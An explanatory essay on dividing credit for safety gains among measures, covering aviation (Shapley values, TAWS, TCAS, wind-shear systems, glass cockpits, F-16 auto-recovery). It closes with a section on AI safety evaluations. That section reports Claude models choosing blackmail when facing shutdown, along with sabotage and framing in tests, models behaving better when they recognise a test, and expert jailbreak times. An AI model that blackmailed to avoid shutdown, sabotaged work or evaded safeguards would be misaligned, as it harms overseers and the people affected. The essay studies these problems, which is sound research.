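An industry safety agenda that Bozin reprints proposed to reduce CFIT through "one or more of" training, enhanced GPWS and satellite navigation. This wording implies that the three are substitutes, and to some extent they are. A crew who know their position from satellite navigation don't need a warning, and a good warning can save a crew who don't know where they are.

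In an invented example, 100 crashes would happen if airlines did nothing. TAWS alone would prevent 90 of them, and better procedures alone would prevent 50. If the two work independently, procedures would also prevent half of the 10 crashes that TAWS would not, so together they would prevent 95. How many of the 95 should we credit to TAWS?

| Order of counting | Credit to TAWS | Credit to procedures | Total |
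|---|---|---|---|
| TAWS first | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| Procedures first | 45 | 50 | 95 |
| Average of both orders | 67.5 | 27.5 | 95 |

If we count TAWS first, it gets credit for all 90 crashes it could have prevented. If we count it last, procedures have already prevented 50, and TAWS gets credit for 90 percent of the other 50, or 45. Both calculations are correct. They differ by the 45 crashes that either measure would have prevented by itself, because whichever measure we count first gets the credit for those.

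The last row of the table is the **Shapley value**, which divides a joint result by averaging what each contributor adds, over every possible order of adding them. It comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953. It is attractive because the shares always add up to the total, two measures that contribute equally in every combination get equal credit, and a measure that never adds anything gets none. In this example, it splits the 45 disputed crashes evenly.

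Splitting the credit evenly is a convention about fairness, and nothing in the accident record shows that it is right. It also requires knowing how many crashes happen with each combination of measures. For two measures, that means with neither, with each alone and with both. CAST had 65 projects by late 2007, which makes about 37 quintillion possible combinations. Airlines have flown with very few of them, so experts would have to fill in almost all the numbers by judgment or with a formula.

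The split of credit also depends on the assumption that the two measures work independently. Some of the crashes that TAWS fails to prevent involve crews who ignore the alert, and these crews may be just as likely to ignore a procedure. Suppose that procedures, counted last, would prevent only one of the 10 remaining crashes instead of five. The two measures together then prevent 91 crashes, and the Shapley values are 65.5 for TAWS and 25.5 for procedures.

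When the measures work independently, we can remove the effect of order by using ratios. TAWS cuts crashes tenfold, whether from 100 to 10 or from 50 to 5, and procedures halve them, whether from 100 to 50 or from 10 to 5. Together they cut crashes twentyfold. If we divide the credit in proportion to the logarithms of the two factors, ten and two, TAWS gets 77 percent. The Shapley value, based on crashes prevented, gives TAWS 67.5 of 95, or 71 percent. Even without the effect of order, the split depends on whether we count crashes prevented or factors of improvement.

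### When one measure needs another

Some measures, such as terrain warning and training pilots to respond to it, prevent more crashes together than the sum of what each would prevent alone. Suppose the warning alone would prevent 40 of 100 crashes, the training alone would prevent none, and both together would prevent 90.

| Order of counting | Credit to warning | Credit to response training | Total |
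|---|---|---|---|
| Warning first | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Training first | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 65 | 25 | 90 |

In the earlier example, TAWS got the most credit when we counted it first. Here the warning gets the most when we count it last, because by then crews have been trained to use it. The credit still depends on the order if we use ratios, since the warning cuts crashes 1.7-fold among untrained crews (from 100 to 60) but tenfold among trained crews (from 100 to 10).

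The CFIT Joint Safety Implementation Team treated TAWS and the crew's response to it as one measure. Its plan required procedures that included the proper reaction to warnings. This makes sense for preventing crashes, because the equipment would lose much of its value without the procedures. But we can't determine how much credit belongs to the device itself from a score for the combined project.

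CAST later had to improve the combination, because nuisance alerts had desensitized pilots to TAWS. According to the FAA, analysts in ASIAS, a program that pools safety data from government and industry, found what was triggering these alerts. CAST used their findings to develop two measures, after which pilots reported fewer nuisance alerts. These measures would do nothing on an aircraft without TAWS, but if they make crews more willing to climb, they prevent crashes that TAWS alone would not have.

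The result also depends on what we count as one measure. Suppose we split the response training into a classroom course and a simulator exercise, and crews need both before they respond any better. The warning's Shapley value then falls from 65 to 56.7, and the two halves of the training get 16.7 each. The training as a whole gets a third more credit only because we listed it as two items.

CAST had to make many such decisions. Its approach and landing team sorted 192 proposed measures into 20 projects. One, on standard procedures, ranked as high priority, but the team dropped it because other projects already covered its contents. A different grouping could have given TAWS a different share of the credit even if the experts had agreed on every effect.

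### What removing TAWS would cost

The share of the decline due to TAWS has no unique value because it depends on which other measures we assume were already in place when TAWS arrived. We can assume one order of introduction or average over all possible orders, but different reasonable choices give different shares.

The question "What would happen if airlines removed TAWS now?" specifies that everything else stays as it is today. Crashes would rise from 5 to 50 in the first example and from 10 to 100 in the second. These numbers may be hard to estimate for real aircraft, but each case has only one correct number, which doesn't depend on how anyone orders or groups the other measures.

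Removing TAWS could mean disabling only its look-ahead function or removing terrain warning altogether. At the accident rates that Honeywell's engineers estimated, 2025's 38.7 million flights would produce about 1.3 CFIT accidents with the enhanced system, 13 without the look-ahead function and 39 with no terrain warning. The last two figures are probably too high for today's flights, since the estimates are almost 20 years old and more runways now have vertical guidance. We also have to decide whether to assume that crews and airlines could reduce the harm, for instance by flying higher approaches.

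The increases in crashes from removing each measure separately don't add up to the total the measures prevent together, so they can't be treated as shares of credit. In the overlapping example, removing TAWS results in 45 more crashes and removing procedures results in 5 more. The sum is 50, although the two together prevent 95. In the example of dependence, removing the warning results in 90 more crashes and removing the training results in 50 more. The sum is 140, although the two together prevent only 90. Converting such figures into percentages of the decline will leave out some of the crashes prevented or count some of them twice.

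Removing a device can add fewer crashes than it once would have, even if the device works as well as before. If new navigation equipment halved the number of crashes in the first example, both with and without TAWS, removing TAWS would add 22.5 crashes instead of 45. An airline could reasonably conclude that TAWS had become less necessary, but not that it had prevented fewer crashes before the new equipment arrived.

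A regulator deciding whether to require another measure needs to know how much it would add to those already in place. CAST reasoned this way when it chose what to fund. According to Matthews, it left out expensive recommendations that would have added little safety. Some of these might have prevented many accidents in 1987, before airlines had adopted the other measures.

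## Applying the same tests to other aviation technologies

Most of the evidence on terrain warning comes from accident counts, expert reviews and reports of individual flights. The evidence on other safety technologies is different, and some of it is better. Engineers have tested collision avoidance in simulated encounters, where they can run the same flight with and without the device. For wind shear, one laboratory has estimated the separate effects of three kinds of protection. Electronic displays spread through light aircraft so quickly that investigators could compare thousands of similar aircraft with and without them. In some fighters, a computer now flies the escape maneuver, so the escape no longer depends on how the pilot responds.

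### Collision avoidance

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) warns pilots about other aircraft. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude, and calculates whether any is on a collision course. A traffic alert prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft. If a collision seems close, a **resolution advisory** instructs them to climb, descend or level off. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate their advisories so that one crew climbs and the other descends. The United States required the system on large aircraft after collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986, and it came into wide use in the mid-1990s.

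According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), the collision risk of jet airliners fell by a factor of nearly 100 between 1970 and 2025, to about one collision in 650 million flight hours. But this period begins more than 20 years before most airliners had TCAS. In the 1970s, controllers began to see each aircraft's altitude on their radar screens, and they later got automatic warnings of conflicts.

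The latest rate is also based on very few collisions. The world's jets fly a little over 75 million hours a year, so a rate of one collision in 650 million hours means one every eight or nine years. Before January 2025 there had been none for nine years. Even at today's level of traffic, jets would have flown only about 675 million hours in that time, and zero collisions in that many hours can't rule out a true rate of one in 225 million.

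Comparing jets with aircraft that mostly lack TCAS doesn't help much either. US general aviation has about one mid-air collision in 4 million flight hours, 160 times the rate for jets. Katz and colleagues list the lack of collision avoidance equipment as one reason, along with heavy traffic near small airports and pilots' reliance on seeing each other. These other differences must be large, because even the most favorable simulations show only a 62-fold reduction from TCAS.

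### The risk ratio

In a simulation, engineers can measure how often the same flights would have had a near mid-air collision without the device, which nobody can observe in service. A near mid-air collision means that two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other, and fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. For recent US studies, engineers started with nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. They fitted a statistical model to the encounters in those tracks, including how aircraft changed course, speed and altitude from moment to moment. They then used the model to generate new encounters and counted how many ended in a near mid-air collision.

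The result is the **risk ratio**:

risk ratio = probability of a near mid-air collision with the system / probability without it

A risk ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference, and 0.1 means it removes 90 percent of the risk. The top of the fraction includes any near collisions that the system causes by sending an aircraft the wrong way. Drawing on earlier simulations, Katz and colleagues report that the risk falls eightfold if one of the two aircraft has TCAS, for a ratio of about 0.125. If both have it and both crews follow their advisories, the risk falls 62-fold, for a ratio of 0.016.

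Those figures depend heavily on whether crews follow their advisories. The average below assumes that both aircraft have TCAS, that each crew independently follows its advisory with the same probability, and that a crew that doesn't respond fares the same as one without TCAS. It uses the eightfold figure for encounters in which one crew responds.

| Chance that each crew follows its advisory | Risk ratio | Reduction in risk |
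|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0.016 | 62-fold |
| 90 percent | 0.046 | 22-fold |
| 75 percent | 0.12 | 8-fold |
| 50 percent | 0.32 | 3-fold |

If one crew in ten fails to respond, the 62-fold reduction shrinks by nearly two-thirds. It shrinks further if both crews tend to fail in the same encounters, for example because both can see an aircraft and think they are safe. If both crews respond in 90 percent of encounters and neither does in the other 10 percent, the reduction is only about ninefold.

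Crews' responses to TCAS are easier to measure than their responses to terrain warnings. TCAS broadcasts a message each time it issues a resolution advisory, and an FAA program combines these messages with tracking data on the aircraft involved. Unlike data from Honeywell's warning units, these records don't depend on an airline sending a unit in for repair, and they survive a crash.

Several of the engineers who wrote the article with Katz worked on ACAS X, the system that will replace TCAS, and the FAA funded their work. That gives them more reason to stress the weaknesses of TCAS than to exaggerate its benefits.

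### Überlingen and Washington

In July 2002 a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154, both equipped with TCAS, collided over Überlingen, Germany. The Tupolev's crew followed a controller's instruction to descend, although their TCAS resolution advisory was to climb. The Boeing's crew followed their advisory to descend. In 2001 a Japan Airlines captain had also obeyed a controller instead of TCAS, and narrowly missed another jet.

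Katz and colleagues attribute the collision partly to a failure of the TCAS logic, which can work badly when its assumptions about an aircraft's movement are wrong. The crew also received conflicting instructions. Procedures now give resolution advisories priority over controllers' instructions, and controllers must stop directing an aircraft once they know its crew is responding to an advisory.

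The calculation above treats a crew that ignores TCAS as if they didn't have it, but the Tupolev's crew did worse than that by descending, because the aircraft TCAS was meant to separate them from was also descending. Adding a safety measure can therefore make another one less effective. A controller and TCAS that each prevent most collisions separately may prevent fewer together than we would expect from their separate rates, unless a rule says which one the crew should follow.

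The collision over Washington in January 2025 showed a different limit of TCAS. An American Eagle regional jet was about to land when it collided with a US Army helicopter at about 300 feet, which is too low for TCAS to issue resolution advisories. Katz and colleagues write that TCAS "performed as intended", and they use the accident to argue for a version of ACAS X for helicopters.

The word "functional" in claims about terrain warning raises the same difficulty. TCAS did not malfunction at Washington, but it gave neither crew an instruction that could have separated the aircraft. A risk ratio averaged over all kinds of encounters overstates the protection TCAS gives on a short final approach, where the true ratio is close to 1 unless a traffic alert helps the crew.

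The evidence that TCAS greatly reduces the risk in a typical encounter is strong, because it comes from a direct comparison whose assumptions about pilots can be checked against real advisories. But there is no good estimate of how much of the hundredfold fall since 1970 is due to TCAS.

### Wind shear

Wind shear is a sudden change in wind speed or direction. Its most dangerous form is the microburst, a strong storm downdraft that spreads out as it nears the ground. An aircraft that flies through one while landing or taking off can lose much of its lift with little height in which to recover.

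A series of airline crashes in the 1970s and 1980s led to three kinds of protection against wind shear. Pilots learned to recognize and avoid microbursts, helped by an FAA training program from 1987. A 1990 rule required airliners to carry equipment that either helps the crew escape from wind shear or uses radar to detect it ahead. The FAA installed detection systems at airports, including a dedicated weather radar at 46 of them during the 1990s.

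MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which helped develop the ground radars, analyzed the results for the FAA. Its *Wind-Shear System Cost Benefit Analysis Update* (Hallowell, Cho and colleagues, 2009) divided the number of US accidents in which the NTSB had named wind shear as a cause or factor by the number of takeoffs and landings.

| Type of flying | Takeoffs and landings at airports with ground systems | Accidents per million, 1975–1985 | Accidents per million, 1995–2007 | Fall |
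|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Over 85 percent | 0.117 (13 accidents) | 0.011 (2 accidents) | 10.6-fold |
| Air taxis | About half | 0.240 (19 accidents) | 0.027 (5 accidents) | 9-fold |
| General aviation | Just over 5 percent | 0.176 (173 accidents) | 0.076 (83 accidents) | 2.3-fold |

General aviation is a useful comparison group because it had no airborne detection equipment and almost no protection from ground systems, though its pilots could benefit from training. Dividing the airlines' 10.6-fold fall by general aviation's 2.3-fold fall leaves a factor of 4.6 that might be due to equipment. Nobody has made this kind of difference-in-differences estimate for terrain warning. The estimate is rough because the airlines' later rate is based on two accidents, and the 95 percent interval for their fall runs from 2.4-fold to almost 100-fold. Airline pilots probably also got more training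 than private pilots.

The equipment doesn't easily explain why the air taxis' accident rate fell ninefold. They didn't routinely have airborne detection either, and only half of their takeoffs and landings were at airports with ground systems. If those airports had half of the risk, even perfect ground systems would only have halved the rate. Adding the laboratory's estimate for pilot training brings the expected fall to 2.7-fold, which is still below 3.2-fold, the lower end of the interval for the actual fall.

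The FAA put its best radars at busy airports with frequent wind shear, so these airports must have had more than half of the risk. But ground systems and training could explain the whole ninefold fall only if these airports had about 85 percent of the risk. Something else, such as better aircraft or weather forecasts, may have helped. If so, it probably helped the airlines too.

### How the laboratory divided the credit

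Hallowell and Cho (2010), in *Wind-Shear System Cost-Benefit Analysis*, treat the three kinds of protection as successive filters:

remaining risk = (1 − *V*) × (1 − *A*) × (1 − *G*)

Here *V* is the probability that the pilot sees and avoids the wind shear, *A* the probability that airborne equipment detects it and gives a warning, and *G* the probability that ground systems do so. They estimated that training would cut the expected cost of accidents in 2010–2032 by 26 percent, airborne equipment would cut the remainder by 56 percent, and ground systems would cut what was then left by 84 percent. The share of the cost remaining is 0.74 × 0.44 × 0.16, or about 0.05, so the total reduction is 95 percent.

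The ground systems account for 27 of those 95 percentage points because the model counts them last. If it counted them first, they would account for 84.

The estimate for training is the least certain. Hallowell and Cho estimated how often microbursts at each airport occur in daylight and clear of cloud and rain. They then assumed that pilots would recognize half of these visible microbursts, but admitted that there was very little hard data for this assumption. On that basis, training would cut the cost by about 26 percent. The reduction would be about 13 percent if pilots recognized only a quarter, and about 39 percent if they recognized three-quarters.

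The effectiveness figures for airborne radar came only from simulations, and the share of airliners that carried it, 63 percent, came from a 2007 telephone poll of industry representatives. The figure for ground systems is better supported. The chance of detection was calculated for each airport from the radar's sensitivity, the surrounding terrain and the local storms, and the results for the two main radar types were compared with field measurements.

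However, the formula counts every wind shear that the equipment detects as an accident prevented. This assumes that equipment that could prevent an accident would prevent it, as the FAA assumed with TAWS.

The formula also assumes that the filters fail independently. Radar works by detecting rain, so airborne and ground radar both have trouble with dry microbursts. If both tend to miss the same ones, the remaining risk is higher than the formula gives.

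Hallowell and colleagues checked the model against airline accident rates from three periods, using it to remove the effect of whatever protection existed in each. If the model is right, all three periods should give the same rate for unprotected flying. The results were close, ranging from 0.104 to 0.117 accidents per million.

Much of that agreement must be luck. With one more accident in 1995–2007, the estimate from that period would have been about 0.16, and with one fewer it would have been about 0.05. The check also tests only the combined effect of the measures in each period, so the model could pass while overestimating the effect of training and underestimating that of radar.

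In the abstract of *Comparative analysis of Terminal Wind-Shear Detection Systems*, Cho, Hallowell and Weber (2008) wrote that the near-zero accident rate "seems to confirm" the benefits of the ground systems. A year later, Cho and Hallowell were more cautious, writing that most experts attributed the improvement to a combination of measures. The accident record supports the later statement. It is good evidence that the three measures together prevented many accidents, but the share of credit given to each comes mostly from the model's assumptions.

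Even an uncertain model can help with decisions about equipment. Hallowell and Cho estimated that training and airborne equipment together removed 68 percent of the expected cost, and would remove 91 percent if every airliner carried forward-looking radar. If ground systems still prevented 84 percent of the remainder, their contribution would fall from 27 percent of the original expected cost to about 8 percent. A regulator might then reasonably close some of the ground radars, even though they had worked well.

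### Electronic displays in light aircraft

Electronic cockpit displays, which Young credited with much of the fall in CFIT among airliners, reached light aircraft in the early 2000s. They combine flight instruments, navigation and engine readings on one or two screens, often with a moving map. Almost all new light aircraft soon had them, which is evidence that buyers and manufacturers wanted the displays but not that the displays made flying safer.

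The NTSB's *Introduction of Glass Cockpit Avionics into Light Aircraft* (2010) compared similar models built from 2002 through 2006, when manufacturers were switching from dials to screens. The figures below come from the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the study, *No Measurable Improvement*, and from Trescott's *NTSB Glass Cockpit Safety Study Concludes Pilots Need More Training*.

| | Electronic displays | Conventional instruments |
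|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 5,516 | 2,848 |
| Accidents, 2002–2008 | 125 | 141 |
| Fatal accidents, 2002–2008 | 39 | 23 |
| Accidents per 100,000 hours, 2006–2007 | 3.77 | 3.71 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, 2006–2007 | 1.03 | 0.43 |
| Share of accidents that were collisions with terrain | 16 percent | 8 percent |

The total accident rates were almost the same, but the fatal accident rate was 2.4 times as high with electronic displays. The NTSB warned that the fatal rates were based on small numbers. Terrain collisions were the only type of accident with a statistically significant difference, and that difference was the opposite of what a moving map should produce.

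Aircraft with displays had 23 accidents per 1,000 aircraft, and those without had 50. Part of that gap probably arose because the conventional aircraft were older on average and had more years in which to crash. Counting accidents per flight hour corrects for this difference in exposure.

Comparing aircraft that had the displays with all of general aviation would also have made the displays look more effective than they were. Trescott notes that US general aviation as a whole had 6.47 accidents per 100,000 hours in 2007. The rate for aircraft with displays was 42 percent lower. New aircraft with conventional instruments did equally well, so the displays did not cause the difference.

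The two groups of aircraft still differed in who flew them and how. Pilots who had accidents in display-equipped aircraft were older, had more flight hours and were more likely to have an instrument rating. Experience should make them safer, but it also allows them to fly in worse weather. AOPA objected in *NTSB report on glass cockpits leaves unanswered questions* that the study ignored the type of mission.

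That objection goes too far, because the NTSB did compare flights by purpose. The two groups had similarly low fatal accident rates on instructional flights, but the display-equipped aircraft had higher rates on personal and business flights. They also had higher rates by day and by night, and in both good and poor visibility. But these categories are broad. A personal flight could be a short trip on a clear afternoon or a long one over mountains in winter.

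The NTSB (2012) later published a presentation in which a manufacturers' association suggested that pilots use the better-equipped aircraft for more challenging flights. If so, the displays might make each flight safer without reducing the accident rate. The presentation also gives some evidence that the equipment helps, because the rate of CFIT accidents in general aviation fell from 0.25 per 100,000 hours in 2004 to 0.12 in 2009, while installed and handheld displays were spreading. But this is another before-and-after comparison, and the FAA's TAWS deadline for many turbine aircraft came partway through the period.

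If pilots do take more risks with better equipment, the usual measure of accidents prevented becomes misleading. Suppose a display halves the risk of any given flight, and pilots respond by choosing flights that are twice as dangerous. The accident rate stays the same. By the formula *N* × (*r*\* − *r*), the display has prevented as many accidents as still happen, because the same flights without it would have had twice as many. But without the display, pilots would have avoided many of those flights. Being able to make them has some value to pilots but doesn't reduce deaths.

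AOPA's Air Safety Institute later studied more than 20,000 piston aircraft built from 1996 through 2010. It concluded that the type of aircraft and the way people fly it matter much more than the instrument panel, according to General Aviation News (2012). AOPA's *Report compares glass analog panel safety* explains that the institute had no flight hours for individual models, so it had to calculate accidents per thousand aircraft-years. It also couldn't identify older aircraft whose owners had replaced the dials with screens. Counting those aircraft as conventional would make any real difference between glass and conventional panels look smaller.

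The displays may also have helped pilots less if they didn't understand them. The FAA had no specific training requirement for the displays, which can fail in unfamiliar ways. In one accident, a blocked air tube removed the airspeed, altitude and rate of climb from the screen. On a conventional panel, the same blockage would have disabled only the airspeed indicator. The NTSB couldn't find a benefit from the displays, but the better training it recommended might have produced one.

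The claim that electronic displays made light aircraft safer is therefore unproven, though differences in how the aircraft were flown could have hidden a moderate benefit. The studies show that we can infer little about a technology's effect on safety from its popularity and apparent usefulness.

### A system that flies the recovery

A fighter pilot in a hard turn can black out because the acceleration forces blood away from the brain. The pilot may then be unable to fly or respond to a terrain warning for about 28 seconds. The automatic ground collision avoidance system, which entered service on the US F-16 in November 2014, takes control and pulls the aircraft up if the pilot doesn't.

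The system had saved eight pilots and seven aircraft by 2019, according to statistics cited in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025).

These systems typically predict, continually, the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery at that moment, and compare that path with a terrain map. To avoid interfering with deliberate low flying, the system should wait until the last moment when a recovery would still clear the ground by a set margin, and then maneuver as hard as the aircraft safely can. The pilot must be able to override it.

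For attribution, this removes most of the uncertainty about correct responses. In the earlier formula for effectiveness, the share of correct responses is close to 1 unless the pilot overrides the maneuver. Engineers can test the other two factors in simulations and flight tests without guessing what a frightened or confused crew would do.

A save by an automatic recovery system is also more convincing evidence than one attributed to a terrain warning, because the recovery begins when there is almost no time left. A terrain warning may sound a minute before impact, when the crew still have time to notice the danger themselves. Suppose an F-16 is 8,000 feet above the ground and losing 500 feet a second when its pilot blacks out. It will hit the ground in 16 seconds, well before the pilot can fly again, so if the system recovers the aircraft, there is very little doubt that the system prevented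 the crash.

It is less certain that the system prevented a crash when the pilot was awake but distracted. The system leaves a margin, so a pilot who looked up a moment later might still have recovered by pulling up harder. The count of seven aircraft may therefore be slightly too high, though it needs a much smaller correction than Honeywell's list of premature descents.

Altunkaya and Özkol also cite a forecast that the system will save 11 aircraft and nine pilots over the remaining life of the F-16. If that forecast covers the whole period since 2014, the system had saved nearly the forecast number of pilots within five years. The forecast may have been too low, those years may have been unusually bad, or the count of saves may be too high.

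Estimating effectiveness from the seven saves also requires the number of equipped F-16s that hit the ground anyway. Altunkaya and Özkol give neither that number nor the hours flown. Even if there were no such crashes, seven successes out of seven would be compatible with a true effectiveness as low as 59 percent. Their simulations produced 849 recoveries from 850 random dives, but they tested a new design rather than the one in service.

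Individual cases therefore provide stronger evidence that the F-16 system has saved lives than they do for any of the other technologies here, but the evidence on how much it has reduced the accident rate is weaker than for TAWS. An automatic system can also cause an accident by taking control at the wrong time, so a full account would subtract any crashes it caused from those it prevented.

Airbus offers an autopilot mode on its airliners that flies TCAS resolution advisories automatically. Comparing those maneuvers with ones that pilots fly by hand in similar encounters would show how much of TCAS's potential benefit is lost when pilots respond late or incorrectly.

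## Crediting AI safety trends to particular techniques

Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish safety results for new models and often credit an improvement to a new technique. Whether the technique deserves the credit depends on how the model would have behaved without it, just as the credit due to terrain warning depends on how many accidents would have happened without it. Airlines can never observe that number, but an AI developer can sometimes retrain the model without the technique and test it.

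### Misbehavior rates in system cards

A system card is a document that describes how a developer tested a new model before release. Anthropic, which makes Claude, tests its models in invented dilemmas and counts how often they do something harmful. In one, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and it has the means to blackmail him.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Claude 4 models of 2025 sometimes chose blackmail in tests, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0 percent. The Jerusalem Post reports that the zero scores began with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic itself ran the tests and reported the results. A score of zero has the same limits as EGPWS's perfect record. Zero cases in 500 tests, for example, would rule out only rates above 0.6 percent, and only in situations like the ones tested.

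Misbehavior has not fallen steadily in Anthropic's broader assessments. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 puts its overall rate of misbehavior about level with that of Opus 4.5, but notes some increases. For the next large model, Claude Mythos Preview, *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the card, lists improvements on essentially all safety measures. In that audit, an AI investigator probes the model in simulated situations, producing scores from 1 to 10. By June 2026 progress had leveled off again, and Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5's behavior as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's.

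Two measures of the same problem can also move in opposite directions. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 makes up facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8, although it is more accurate overall. This can happen if the newer model declines to answer less often. For example, out of 100 questions, the old model might get 60 right and 10 wrong and decline 30, while the new one gets 75 right and 12 wrong and declines 13.

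Risk can rise even as misbehavior becomes less frequent. According to *Section 4a*, part of the same outside summary, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, meaning that its behavior best matched what the company intended. Anthropic also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released, because a more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves. If misbehavior becomes half as frequent but four times as damaging, the expected harm doubles. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates that model's alignment risk as very low, but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

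### The time it takes to break a safeguard

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models built by other organizations. It measures, among other things, how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, a way of getting a model to answer many kinds of requests it should refuse. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. On requests related to biological weapons and other misuse of biology, the first took 10 minutes to jailbreak and the second took more than 7 hours.

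The UK government announced this as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". However, the comparison covers only two systems, and AISI does not say that they came from the same developer. The 10-minute attack also used a publicly known weakness, while the later one required a new jailbreak. An expert who had to invent the first attack would have needed longer than 10 minutes, so part of the 40-fold difference depends on whether somebody had already published a working attack.

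AISI found more limited progress outside biology and in models that anyone can download, and it found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested.

AISI credits the improvement to several measures that companies introduced together, including safety training, software that monitors conversations as they happen, and faster repair of newly discovered jailbreaks. The 40-fold figure doesn't separate their effects. A developer could find out more by letting evaluators attack versions of the same system that each lack one of these measures. Each version would need a different team of attackers, since a team that had broken one version would find the next one easier to break.

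### What else changes between models

A new model differs from the old one in many ways besides the technique that gets the credit.

| What changes | How it can affect the measured rate |
|---|---|
| Capability | A more capable model may understand a harmful request better, or be better at carrying it out |
| Training data | The new data may include published descriptions of the test |
| Other safeguards | Several new kinds of safety training may arrive together, along with filters outside the model |
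| The test itself | A new version may add, drop or reword situations |
| Access to tools | A model that can send emails or run programs can do things that a chatbot can only describe |
| Evaluation awareness | The model may behave better because it recognizes the test |

Kutasov and colleagues give examples of several of these. They did most of their experiments on models whose main training took place before Anthropic published the blackmail tests, so their training data could not have described the tests. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the test's story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

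Access to tools helps explain why the Claude 4 models did badly on the blackmail tests. The tests had the models act on their own with tools, while nearly all of their safety training consisted of ordinary conversations. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the safety training had left a gap, and that other parts of the training had not taught the models to blackmail.

### Safety scores that follow capability

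In aviation, we could partly correct for general improvement by comparing CFIT with other accidents. The nearest equivalent in AI is to correct for capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) argued for this by showing that many supposed safety scores rise as models become more capable. It defined "safetywashing" as presenting such gains as progress on safety.

Researchers collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics and medicine. They combined these results into one capability score per model, weighting the benchmarks so that the scores varied as much as possible between models. Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100 percent would mean identical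 rankings.

The correlation was 78.7 percent for MT-Bench, which developers used to test alignment with human preferences. The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at an average of only 67.5 percent. By this measure, MT-Bench was at least as much a capability test as the capability benchmarks themselves. A developer could have improved its MT-Bench score just by training a larger model.

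A high correlation doesn't prove that capability causes the safety score to rise. Companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training, just as airlines with the best equipment often have the best-trained crews. If so, removing the part of the score that rises with capability would also remove some of the effect of safety work.

Later research has found that the relationship varies from test to test. In *PropensityBench* (2025), the correlation between users' ratings of a model's quality and its safety score was only about 0.10. AISI also found a weak link between scientific knowledge and resistance to attacks, with an R² of 0.097. R² is the square of the correlation, so AISI's figure corresponds to a correlation with a magnitude of about 0.31, roughly three times that in *PropensityBench*.

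Even on a single test, the answer can depend on the scoring. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a test in which models decide whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. Across 20 models, the official score correlated at 0.76 with general knowledge. The share of harmless records that a model correctly accepted correlated at only 0.16, although the figure had been 0.85 when they had tested just nine models. A program that always answered "unsafe" would also get a higher official score than five of the 21 models with usable results.

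In tests of blackmail and leaking secrets, Wang and colleagues found that more capable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44. A safety technique could therefore be working even if the rate of misbehavior on such a test stays level from one generation to the next, because greater capability would otherwise have raised it.

A benchmark's name is not a reliable guide to what it measures either. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of supposedly the same safety property often ranked the models differently. The accuracy score on a popular test of social bias correlated more strongly with reasoning ability than with other bias tests. That score is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. Developers therefore have to check each test for the effect of capability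 rather than apply one general correction.

### Training again without one component

**Ablation** means retraining or rerunning an AI system without one component to measure what that component contributes. Kutasov and colleagues used it to explain the fall in misbehavior between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, mostly through experiments on smaller models. The figures below are Claude Sonnet 4's average rates of misbehavior on three tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

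| Extra training | Misbehavior rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in situations like the tests | 15% |
| Similar situations, with responses that also reason about ethics | About 3% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |
| The same advice, without revising the users' questions | 2% |
| The same advice, without the final rewrite of the responses | 19% |

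In the final rewrite, Claude revised each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave. Kutasov and colleagues credit this step with a 19-fold reduction, from 19 percent to 1 percent, but they also say that the difference between 1 and 2 percent is within the margin of error. If the true rate after the rewrite were 2 percent, the reduction would be only about tenfold. The drop in percentage points is more reliable, since it is 17 or 18 of the 22 points either way.

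This measures what the rewrite contributes when all the other steps are in place. The rewrite would do nothing by itself, because there would be no responses to revise. In a different experiment, training the model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, a 71 percent reduction. The advice cut the average rate in the other experiment by about 95 percent. The two reductions can't be added, which is the problem of overlap that the Shapley value settles by convention.

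The second row of the table covers training on situations like the tests. This training reduced misbehavior on the tests, especially when the responses included good reasoning, but not in a broader audit that it had not targeted. Anthropic trained only two released models this way, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The clean record on blackmail began with Haiku 4.5, so it started partly because of training that resembled the test. Sonnet 4.5 also had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the test.

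Opus 4.5 is better evidence of a real improvement, because Anthropic did not train it on those situations. However, Anthropic used several of the new techniques on it at once, along with other changes to its training. Kutasov and colleagues show that some of the techniques work on smaller models, but they don't report what Opus 4.5 would have scored without each one. Their results make it likely that the techniques caused much of the fall, but they don't show how much each contributed.

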